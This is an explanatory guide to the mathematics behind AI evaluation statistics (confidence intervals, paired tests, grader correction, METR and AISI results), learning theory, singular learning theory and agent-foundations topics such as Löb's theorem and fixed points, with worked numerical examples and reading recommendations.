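The score also varies because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Miller gives an example in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The choice of questions then contributes 1/12 to the variance, and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. Asking each question four times and averaging the results reduces only the second part, to 1/24, which halves the total variance. Using four times as many questions instead would cut the total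 by three quarters.

Whether to count the choice of questions as a source of uncertainty depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers all questions like them. The usual formula suits generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, so two models may differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in general. The underlying publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how hard each question is. Mixed models can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

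### Small samples and zero failures

Miller's formula fails when a model answers every question correctly. With a score of 20 out of 20, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators with fewer than a few hundred questions shouldn't rely on the central limit theorem. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

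They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from p. For a score of 20 out of 20, this means 1 − p ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/20). Squaring and simplifying gives p ≥ 1/(1 + 3.84/20), or 84%. The Bayesian method treats all accuracies as equally likely at first, then applies Bayes' rule, and also gives a lower limit of 84%.

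The bootstrap, another popular method, draws a new sample from the observed results with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times to measure how much the score varies. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages, and Bowyer et al. and Arawjo advise against it for small samples. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, every new sample scores 100%, so the bootstrap also gives an uncertainty of zero.

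Safety evaluations often test for rare failures. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is 37% at p = 1% and 4.8% at p = 3%. Seeing no failures in 100 trials therefore rules out only failure rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. For larger samples of n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so an evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

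### Two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. Suppose the results on 200 questions are:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 140 | 20 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

Model A scores 80% and model B 75%. Subtracting B's score from A's on each question gives 1 on 20 questions, −1 on 10 and 0 on the other 170. These differences have a mean of 10/200, or 5 points, and a variance of 30/200 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The standard error of the mean is √(0.1475/200), or about 2.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give √((0.16 + 0.1875)/200), or about 4.2 points.

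The paired error is smaller because many of the same questions are easy or hard for both models, and subtracting their scores removes this shared variation. The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.58 here. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the textbook rule that an unpaired comparison needs about 1/(1 − correlation) times as many questions for the same precision, or 2.4 times as many in this example. Miller's sample-size formula subtracts the covariance between the models, although the paper describes it as unpaired.

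Even with pairing, the interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points, so it just includes zero. McNemar's test gives a similar result using only the 30 questions on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, called the p-value, would be about 0.10. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

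An evaluator can plan for this. A test will detect a real difference 80% of the time if the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Reaching significance takes 1.96 of these, and the other 0.84 is needed because a normal variable has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. If the true difference is 5 points and the variance is 0.1475 as above, this takes (2.8/0.05)² × 0.1475, or about 460 questions. Miller's example, with a difference of 3 points, needs 969.

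Researchers still disagree about the best method for small paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation that accounts for the correlation between models. Arawjo reports that this calculation performs worse beyond about 125 questions. He offers a software package, evalstats, that selects a method based on sample size and does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items.

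### Related questions and imperfect graders

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one passage are not independent if a model that misreads the passage gets most of them wrong. If every pair of questions in a group of m has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent questions. With ten questions per group and ρ = 0.74, this factor is 7.7, so 100 questions give about as precise an average as 13 independent ones.

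In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured a correlation of 0.74 on school mathematics problems with many variants per template. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

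Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between questions in the same group by adding the products of their deviations from the mean score. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the method needs many groups. In Qiu's tests with ten templates, intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time. Widening the usual intervals with a correlation estimated from other questions worked better, as long as the score was a simple success rate.

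The same problem arises when an evaluator rewords one question in several ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles it by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

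Another source of error is the grader, which is often a language model, as in Paulo and colleagues' study of bad career advice. Suppose an AI judge rates 30% of 1,000 answers as harmful. On another 100 answers, it rates 32 as harmful and people rate 26, so it seems to overestimate the rate by 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 24%. If the judge's 32 include eight that people rated harmless, and people's 26 include two that the judge rated harmless, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 3.4 points, compared with 1.4 for the raw judge scores. The raw interval of 27 to 33% would be too narrow and centered too high. Arawjo extends this kind of correction, called prediction-powered inference, to common statistical tests, and warns that it is still needed when the judge and people agree closely.

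### Many comparisons

If two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level gives a "significant" difference about one time in 20. Over 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here to 0.0025, which brings that chance below 5%. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since eight models and five prompts make 40 combinations and 780 pairs to compare. When all the comparisons use the same questions, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary, and Arawjo recommends methods that account for the overlap.

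METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had to account for false alarms from running many tests when it changed its testing software. METR (2026) compared the old and new software on each of the 170 tasks in its original suite and found a significant difference on three. Testing 170 tasks at the 5% level could produce eight or nine false alarms, so three is no cause for concern. It also tested five models across all the tasks, and two scored significantly higher with the old software. The chance of two or more false alarms in five independent tests is about 2%, so METR was right to take that result more seriously.

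### Three successes in ten, then six

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (a version saved at another point in the model's development) finished it in 6 of 10 runs.

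Fisher's exact test fixes the total at nine successes in 20 runs and calculates how likely each split between the two checkpoints would be by chance. Of the 167,960 ways to choose which nine runs succeed, 31,060 (18.5%) give the first checkpoint three successes or fewer. An equally large imbalance in the other direction is just as likely, so the p-value is about 0.37, and the counts alone do not establish an improvement. Given the first checkpoint's three successes, the later one would have needed nine for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

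Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test tends to be conservative. Their Bayesian method, again starting with all success rates equally likely, gives a probability of about 90% that the later checkpoint has the higher success rate on this attack. The later checkpoint also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never finished it. An improvement is therefore plausible, but its size is very uncertain. AISI would need about 40 runs per checkpoint to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 60%, and each run can use up to 100 million tokens. Even then, the result would apply only to one simulated network.

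### Why METR's interval is so wide

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR fits a curve for the probability of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

The suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. The easier tasks provide little information about where the curve crosses 50%. On such a curve, a task's contribution to the precision of the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%, so one task near the horizon contributes about as much as 13 that the model nearly always completes. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger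 boat (benchmark), METR*, gives the same explanation for the wide interval of an earlier model.

The interval extends much further up than down because only tasks too long for the model can set an upper limit. METR (2026) noted in March that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the data can hardly distinguish a horizon of 30 hours from one of 50. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

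Adding long tasks helps. When METR went from 14 long tasks to 31, the upper limit for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Repeating the same tasks would help less, since a model often gets the same result every time it attempts a given task. The tasks also fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, so METR's bootstrap resamples families first, then tasks, then attempts.

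The interval leaves out some uncertainty. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. It thinks 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. It also thinks correcting for the noise might lower the longest horizons by about 30%, though it is very unsure of that figure.

### What an evaluator should learn

The using level is enough for most routine evaluations. Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, calculates ordinary standard errors, and SciPy, a common Python library, calculates Wilson intervals. The evaluator still has to specify which results are independent and which comparisons are paired, and a mistake in either can be worse than a slightly inaccurate interval.

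Someone who designs evaluations should be able to derive the standard errors above, which takes little more than the rules for the variance of a sum. They also need to adapt these formulas to designs with, say, several prompts per question and several runs per prompt. Only people who develop new statistical methods need to prove results such as the central limit theorem.

Simulation is a good way to check a derivation or replace one that is too hard. For example, a learner can simulate 10,000 tests of 20 questions for a model whose true accuracy is 95%, compute a confidence interval from each test, and count how many intervals contain the true accuracy. The usual formula's interval contains it about 64% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 92%.

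## Learning theory and singular learning theory

An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can be fairly sure that the model fails less than about 1% of the time. This works because the evaluator chose the model before seeing the trials. But training searches a huge number of candidate models for one that does well on the data, and some will do well by luck. Learning theory studies how much data it takes to make such luck unlikely. Its researchers mostly prove theorems, so they need more mathematics than the experimenters in the previous sections.

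### How many examples are enough

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the subject with someone learning to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. The papayas come from an unknown probability distribution. A hypothesis is a rule that labels each papaya tasty or not tasty, and its error is the probability that it mislabels a new papaya from the same distribution. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner considers.

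A rule that memorizes the sample and calls every other papaya not tasty makes no mistakes on the sample. If half of all papayas are tasty and no two are alike, its error on new papayas is still 50%. The learner therefore has to restrict the class of rules it considers before seeing the data.

Suppose the hypothesis class is finite and contains a perfect hypothesis, and the learner picks any hypothesis that fits all m training examples. The sample may be unrepresentative, so no method can guarantee success every time. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning instead requires an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small and 1 − δ is called the confidence.

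A hypothesis with an error above ε labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such hypothesis fits is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is also the reasoning behind the Bonferroni correction. If the class has |H| hypotheses, this sum is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring it to be at most δ and solving for m gives

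m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

For 2²⁰ hypotheses (about a million), an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.01, this is (13.9 + 4.6)/0.05, so 370 examples suffice. A single hypothesis would need 93. Having a million hypotheses only quadruples the requirement because it grows with the logarithm of their number.

A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 × 10⁹) possible settings. The logarithm of this number is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, so by the bound, about 2 × 10¹¹ examples are enough, or about 220 per parameter. For an image classifier with a million parameters, the same calculation gives 220 million images, yet such networks often work well after training on tens of thousands. The bound allows this because it gives a number of examples that is sufficient but may not be necessary. Language models train on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, but the bound doesn't apply to them because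 tokens from one document aren't independent and no model predicts text perfectly.

The bound also counts every setting of the parameters as a separate candidate, even if many settings compute the same function. Singular learning theory deals with this problem.

### VC dimension and regret

Some infinite classes are learnable too. Suppose each hypothesis is a rectangle on the chart of colour and softness, with sides parallel to the axes, and labels the papayas inside it as tasty. The bound above doesn't apply, because there are infinitely many rectangles. But an exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book shows that 4 ln(4/δ)/ε examples suffice if the learner picks the smallest rectangle around the tasty ones. With the same ε and δ as before, that is 480 examples.

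The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension explains why. It is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Four points arranged in a diamond have 16 possible labellings, and some rectangle produces each of them. With five points, any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains the fifth, so no rectangle can exclude only the fifth. The VC dimension of rectangles is therefore 4. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. For common neural networks, it is at least about as large as the number of parameters, so the resulting bounds are again far too large.

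PAC learning concerns predictions. For learners that act, theorists use regret, which is how far a learner's total reward falls short of what the best option would have earned. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 on 60% of pulls and another pays 1 on 50%, and the learner has 10,000 pulls. If it tries each machine 100 times and then stays with the one that did better, the trials add 10 to its expected regret. It also has about a 7.7% chance of choosing the worse machine, which would add another 980, so the total expected regret is about 85. Trying each machine 500 times raises the regret from the trials to 50 but almost eliminates the risk of choosing the worse machine, so the total falls to about 51.

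A typical theorem shows that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round tends to zero. Such theorems usually assume that the learner can recover from mistakes. If one option could destroy everything the learner owns, the learner couldn't safely find out which.

### Sets of probability distributions

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda tries to build a mathematical theory of agents as learners that researchers could use to prove an agent will behave as intended. One obstacle is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains a perfect hypothesis. Bayesian learning usually makes a similar assumption, that the true environment is among those the agent considers. The real world contains the agent itself and many other things at least as complex, so the agent can't compute a full description of it.

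Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis leave some questions open. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set.

Suppose lever A pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent knows only that lever B pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. A Bayesian agent that considers all values in this range equally likely expects 0.55 from B and chooses it. An infra-Bayesian agent compares 0.5 with B's worst case, 0.3, and chooses A. This guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever B's true probability is, but the agent will miss out if B is the better lever.

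Adding mixtures of distributions to a set never changes the worst case, because the expected reward under a mixture always lies between the expected rewards under its parts. For example, if B pays with probability 0.3 under one distribution and 0.8 under another, it pays with probability 0.55 under an even mixture of the two. Theorists can therefore add all mixtures to every set, which makes the sets convex, without changing what the agent does. This lets them use theorems about convex sets. One such theorem is that the worst-case values for all possible reward functions completely determine a closed convex set, so theorists can work with either the set or those values in a proof.

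The theory needs measure theory because an agent that never stops has infinitely long histories. Any particular infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, so adding up the probabilities of countably many of them always gives zero. Measure theory instead assigns probabilities to sets of sequences.

Functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces, treats a probability distribution as a single point in such a space. A closed and bounded set of these points may have no worst case, because every distribution in it has a worse one, so a proof has to show that a worst case exists. The full theory also replaces distributions with scaled distributions plus a constant, which keeps an agent's later decisions consistent with its original plan. All this concerns idealized agents, and a person who runs experiments on current language models doesn't need it.

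### Many settings for one function

Singular learning theory (SLT), which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, applies to neural networks. Classical statistics approximates the loss near its minimum by a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction. That approximation fails for networks whose loss is flat in some directions, as it is along the curve wv = 2.5, where the two-weight network always predicts 5.

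SLT instead measures the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. What matters is how fast this volume shrinks as ε approaches zero. With a single parameter, the volume is just a length:

| | Loss w² | Loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Values of w with loss below 0.01 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.32 to 0.32 |
| Values of w with loss below 0.0001 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Length of this range | 2ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/4) |
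| Learning coefficient λ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Complexity penalty λ ln n for n = 10,000 examples | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The learning coefficient λ is the exponent of ε. The second derivative of w⁴ at zero is zero, so the quadratic approximation to w⁴ there is constant, as it is for a loss that doesn't depend on w.

For an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, the region within ε of the minimum loss has volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so the coefficient is d/2. Each direction contributes 1/2 if the loss rises quadratically along it, 1/4 if it rises like the fourth power, and 0 if it doesn't change. The two-weight network's loss is constant along the curve and rises quadratically across it, so its coefficient is 1/2 instead of 1.

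We can't always separate the directions like this. The loss w²v² is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The exponent of ε is still 1/2, but the area now includes a logarithmic factor. SLT uses a second number for this, the multiplicity m, which is one more than the power of the logarithm, so here m = 2.

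### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner gives every parameter setting w a weight, φ(w)e^(−nL_n(w)), where φ is the prior density and L_n is the average loss on n examples. The free energy F_n of a region of parameters is minus the logarithm of the total weight in that region, so a region with lower free energy has more posterior probability.

Let w* be the best setting in a region. Settings whose loss exceeds that of w* by much more than 1/n lose nearly all their weight, while the others keep most of it. The total is therefore roughly e^(−nL_n(w*)) times the volume for ε = 1/n. That volume is proportional to n^(−λ)(ln n)^(m−1), so up to terms that stay bounded,

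F_n ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n.

This is Watanabe's free energy formula. Its first term rewards a good fit and its second penalizes complexity. For the loss w², with a prior density of 1, the total weight is exactly √(π/n), and its negative logarithm is 4.03 at n = 10,000. For w⁴, the negative logarithm is 1.71 at the same n. The formula gives 4.6 and 2.3 instead because it leaves out bounded terms.

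*Patterning* (2026) explains that if two solutions have the same loss, the posterior eventually favors the one with the lower coefficient. If the losses differ, which solution it favors can depend on the amount of data. Suppose solution A has the lowest possible loss and a coefficient of 50, while solution B's loss is 0.01 higher and its coefficient is 10. At 10,000 examples, leaving out the terms they share, A's free energy is 50 × ln(10,000) ≈ 461 and B's is 0.01 × 10,000 + 10 × ln(10,000) ≈ 192. The posterior favors B because its free energy is lower. At 100,000 examples, the totals are 576 for A and 1,115 for B, so the posterior favors A. Researchers call this switch, which occurs at about 43,000 examples, a phase transition.

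Such switches are part of why SLT appeals to alignment researchers. Two networks with the same loss may have learned different things, and they would like to detect the difference before it affects how the networks behave in use. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares the present state of AI to early steam engines, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters.

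### Estimating the learning coefficient

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with a billion dimensions, so the estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023 samples random parameter settings near the trained ones. It draws each setting w with probability proportional to e^(−tK(w)), where K(w) is the excess loss and t is a large number. By the reasoning above, the total weight Z is about ct^(−λ) for some constant c (ignoring any logarithm). The average of K over the draws is −d ln Z/dt, which is λ/t, so multiplying this average by t gives λ. For K = w², the draws follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2t), so the estimate is t × 1/(2t) = 1/2, the correct value.

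In practice, software produces the draws by taking gradient steps on the loss and adding random noise to each step. A penalty of (γ/2)|w − w*|² keeps the draws near the trained parameters w*, so the result is a local learning coefficient. The penalty can also distort the estimate. With K = w², it reduces the variance of w to 1/(2t + γ), so if t and γ are both 100, the estimate is 100/300, or 1/3 instead of 1/2. Doing this calculation shows a researcher why to vary the settings before trusting a result.

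Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked the estimates against direct measurements of how coarsely a model can be quantized. Quantization rounds every parameter to one of a limited number of values to save memory. A model with a low coefficient has a larger region of good settings around it, so it should withstand coarser rounding. For checkpoints of Pythia, an open family of language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest number of rounding intervals that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98).

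Urdshals and colleagues left the remaining checkpoints out of the fit. Both quantities rise during training, so the close fit within each run is weaker evidence than it appears from the 98% figure. They also say the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true coefficients.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether the coefficient measures anything that ordinary curvature doesn't. The study measured each of Pythia-1B's 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 checkpoints as the model learned to match brackets. The usual sampler moved weights by several times their typical size, far enough to change the predictions. When sampling was restricted to a region where the predictions hardly changed, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and the fourth-order correction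 made up only about 0.03% of the estimate.

Ji and colleagues then compared changes in a component's total curvature with changes in the effect of removing it. After adjusting for overall loss, weight size and training time, they found a median rank correlation of 0.51. The correlation was still 0.50 when they compared each component's curvature with the typical removal effect across the model, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the components share. The number of strongly curved directions in a component was a more specific measure, but it also comes from the quadratic approximation. In this model and on this task, then, the fourth-power directions that distinguish SLT from older theory contributed almost nothing to the local estimates.

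### Does SLT explain why networks generalize?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues that SLT doesn't explain generalization. It describes which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers, but those need not do well on new data. His example is a learner with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree up to four. It satisfies SLT's conditions but isn't guaranteed to generalize well. One reader of the post objected that it wasn't clear which functions in the example had the lowest learning coefficient.

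The coefficients are easier to work out for straight lines. Suppose one model predicts a + b³x and another predicts a³ + bx. Both can represent every line. When the true line is flat, b³ has to be zero in the first model, so the loss rises like b⁶ and b contributes only 1/6 to the coefficient. Adding 1/2 from a gives 2/3, compared with 1 for a sloping line. The first model is therefore biased towards flat lines, and by the same calculation the second is biased towards lines through the origin. Which model generalizes better depends on the lines that occur in the data. SLT correctly describes both biases, but a full explanation of why neural networks generalize would also have to show why their biases suit real images and text.

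SLT's defenders distinguish the question of how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so well. SLT largely answers the first for Bayesian learners, because Watanabe proved that their expected excess error on new data is about λ/n, and λ can be far below d/2. The defenders accept that an answer to the second has to involve facts about neural networks. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* adds that the alternative explanation Skalse prefers is also a theory of singular models, and that researchers could study how it relates to the learning coefficient. Skalse's objection seems right about what SLT has shown so far, but it doesn't rule out a fuller explanation that builds on SLT.

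Critics also point out that developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), not Bayesian learning. *My impression of singular learning theory* expresses doubt that SGD has a mechanism that draws it towards singular points. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) gives a partial answer by modelling SGD's late stage as diffusion through a porous material. With reasonable settings, if SGD has a long-run distribution around a solution, that distribution is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior (one that weights the data differently), adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region.

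Finally, the theorems hold in the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* says that with finite data the errors could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. For example, the one-parameter loss w⁴ + 0.01w² is quadratic close to zero, so its coefficient is 1/2. But the w⁴ term is larger wherever the loss exceeds 0.0002, so with fewer than about 5,000 examples the learner behaves much as if the coefficient were 1/4. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) gives this near-flatness as a reason to expect SLT to be useful, since gradient noise hides the difference between a nearly flat direction and a flat one. On either view, a researcher studying a real network measures an effective coefficient at some scale, not the coefficient in the theorem.

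### What to read, and in what order

The standard introduction to PAC learning is Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book. In a draft, they list basic probability, linear algebra and algorithms as prerequisites and describe the first three parts as suitable for first-year graduate students. Readers can follow the proof for finite classes without measure theory, but they need to be comfortable with proofs.

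Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* recommends part I of the book and chapter 21, on learning from a sequence of examples. Next come Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, for problems like the slot machines, and papers on regret in reinforcement learning. For mathematical background, it lists selected chapters of Kreyszig's introduction to functional analysis and Durrett's *Probability*. The list puts the general mathematics first, but most people would do better to start with PAC learning and leave functional analysis until they reach infra-Bayesianism and can see why they need it. Kosoy warns that she hasn't read every entry in full and that some may not be the best sources.

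*Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* is also available as recordings, with homework and notes, for people catching up on the background to Kosoy's agenda. It also points to an unfinished series of posts on infra-Bayesianism by Brittany Gelb. *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* covers the agenda itself, but the sound is poor. A person who can't yet follow a proof at lecture speed should work through the book first, since Gergely and Kōshin asked for the proficiency of a mathematics major in their similar course.

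*Learn about SLT*, a guide from the research organization Timaeus, describes two separate routes. The applied route is for estimating learning coefficients and assumes a background in machine learning. It starts with Lau and colleagues' paper and *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an informal explanation by Hoogland and van Wingerden. Learners then work through the notebooks for devinterp, Timaeus's software, read summaries of studies that track the coefficient during training, and try the estimator on their own models. Before using it on a language model, they should test it on losses whose coefficients they know, such as w², w⁴ and w²v². In 2024, Furman and Lau ran a larger version of this test on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers.

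The theoretical route assumes a background in mathematics (especially algebraic geometry), physics or statistical learning theory. Algebraic geometry provides changes of variables that turn a complicated loss into a product of powers. For the loss w² + v², substituting w = uv gives v²(u² + 1). The factor u² + 1 is never zero, so only v² matters, but the substitution also multiplies small areas by |v|. Integrating |v| over the range where v² < ε gives an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1, as expected for two quadratic directions. Hironaka's resolution of singularities theorem guarantees that suitable substitutions exist for every analytic loss, though they can be hard to find.

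This route begins with Liam Carroll's series *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* and Zach Furman's pen-and-paper exercises, which Timaeus tells serious learners to do. Watanabe's two textbooks come later, and *Singular learning theory part 1* starts a series of notes on both for readers with undergraduate mathematics. The "Green Book", *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018), has exercises in every chapter and proves most results by assuming a few technical ones. The missing proofs are in the "Grey Book", *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), a difficult research monograph. Its first chapter outlines the proofs, chapters 2 to 5 cover the background quickly, and chapter 6 has the main proofs. People who want to prove new theorems about singular models will need the Grey Book, but those who only estimate coefficients can skip it.

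## Mathematics for agent foundations and for debate

Agent foundations and the theory of debate offer few tasks like estimating a learning coefficient, which people can do with software without being able to prove anything about it. Researchers in these fields study agents and judges that mostly don't exist yet, so they have little to measure and usually produce definitions or theorems. To find out whether a definition is good, they have to prove what follows from it. The proofs can be short, but they draw on logic, decision theory, game theory, causal graphs and computational complexity, which the experimental work above hardly uses.

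### Self-reference and provability

An AI system that designs its successor, or deals with copies of itself, has to reason about reasoning like its own. Mathematicians study a simplified version of this problem in provability logic, which covers what a formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference) can prove about its own proofs. A central result is Löb's theorem. If a system that includes arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

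Nate Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, a reading list for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends a paper by Barasz and colleagues that applies provability logic to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the paper, the players are programs that can read each other's code. Each can be written to cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and to defect otherwise.

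The two programs cooperate, although it looks as though each would wait for the other. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. This argument can be formalized within the formal system, so the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, the system then proves P, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates.

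Löb's theorem also creates a problem for an agent that wants to approve a successor. Suppose the successor will take only actions it has proved safe, using the same formal system as the agent. The agent would like to prove, for every action, "if the successor proves this action safe, then it is safe". But by the theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe itself. Soares calls this the Löbian obstacle. Researchers have proposed several partial solutions, and a reader who can't follow the proof can't tell which of them actually avoid the problem.

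### Rational choice and fixed points

Decision theory studies which choices are rational. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap to an option it prefers, and after three swaps it will have its original option and three fewer pennies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences contain no such cycles and satisfy a few other conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a quantity called utility.

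Their theorem assumes we know what each action would lead to. Soares gives an example in which this is unclear. A short program contains both an agent and its environment, and the agent can choose among three actions. Because of a mistake in its model of the world, it takes the second action and gets the middle outcome, though the third would have given it the best one. But the agent is deterministic, so it could never have taken the third action. In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "if the agent takes the third action, it gets the worst outcome" is just as true as the same statement with the best outcome. An agent that finds a proof of the worst-outcome statement will avoid the third action, which makes the statement true. In his guide, Soares treats a satisfactory definition of "would have" as an open problem.

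Game theory studies agents whose best choices depend on what the others choose. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. An equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning a value x for which a function f gives f(x) = x. Scott Garrabrant, a former MIRI researcher quoted in Soares's guide, advises people who want to enter agent foundations to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems. He also found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later ones much less so.

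Forecasts that affect what they predict are an example. If a website says that a restaurant will be full with probability p, some people stay away, and the true probability becomes 1 − p/2. A forecast of 0.9 would make the true probability 0.55. The only forecast that stays correct once people read it is 2/3, since 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Such a forecast exists whenever the true probability is a continuous function f of the forecast p. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must be zero somewhere from 0 to 1. Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium uses a higher-dimensional version of this result. An agent that predicts its own behaviour faces the same problem as the website, because its prediction can change what it does.

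### When one variable makes two others independent

A third question in agent foundations is which summaries of the world different agents would arrive at. If an AI system's concepts correspond to ours, we have some hope of telling it what we want. Researchers study this question with information theory and causal graphs, starting from conditional independence.

A box holds two coins. One lands heads 90% of the time, and the other lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it twice. Each flip has a 50% chance of heads, so if the flips were independent, the chance of two heads would be 25%. The actual chance is ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 41%. Seeing heads on the first flip raises the chance of heads on the second from 50% to 0.41/0.5 = 82%, because the coin is then more likely to be the one that favours heads.

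Once we know which coin it is, the first flip tells us nothing more about the second. For the coin that favours heads, the chance of two heads is 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9. In general, X and Y are independent given Λ if

P(x, y | λ) = P(x | λ) P(y | λ)

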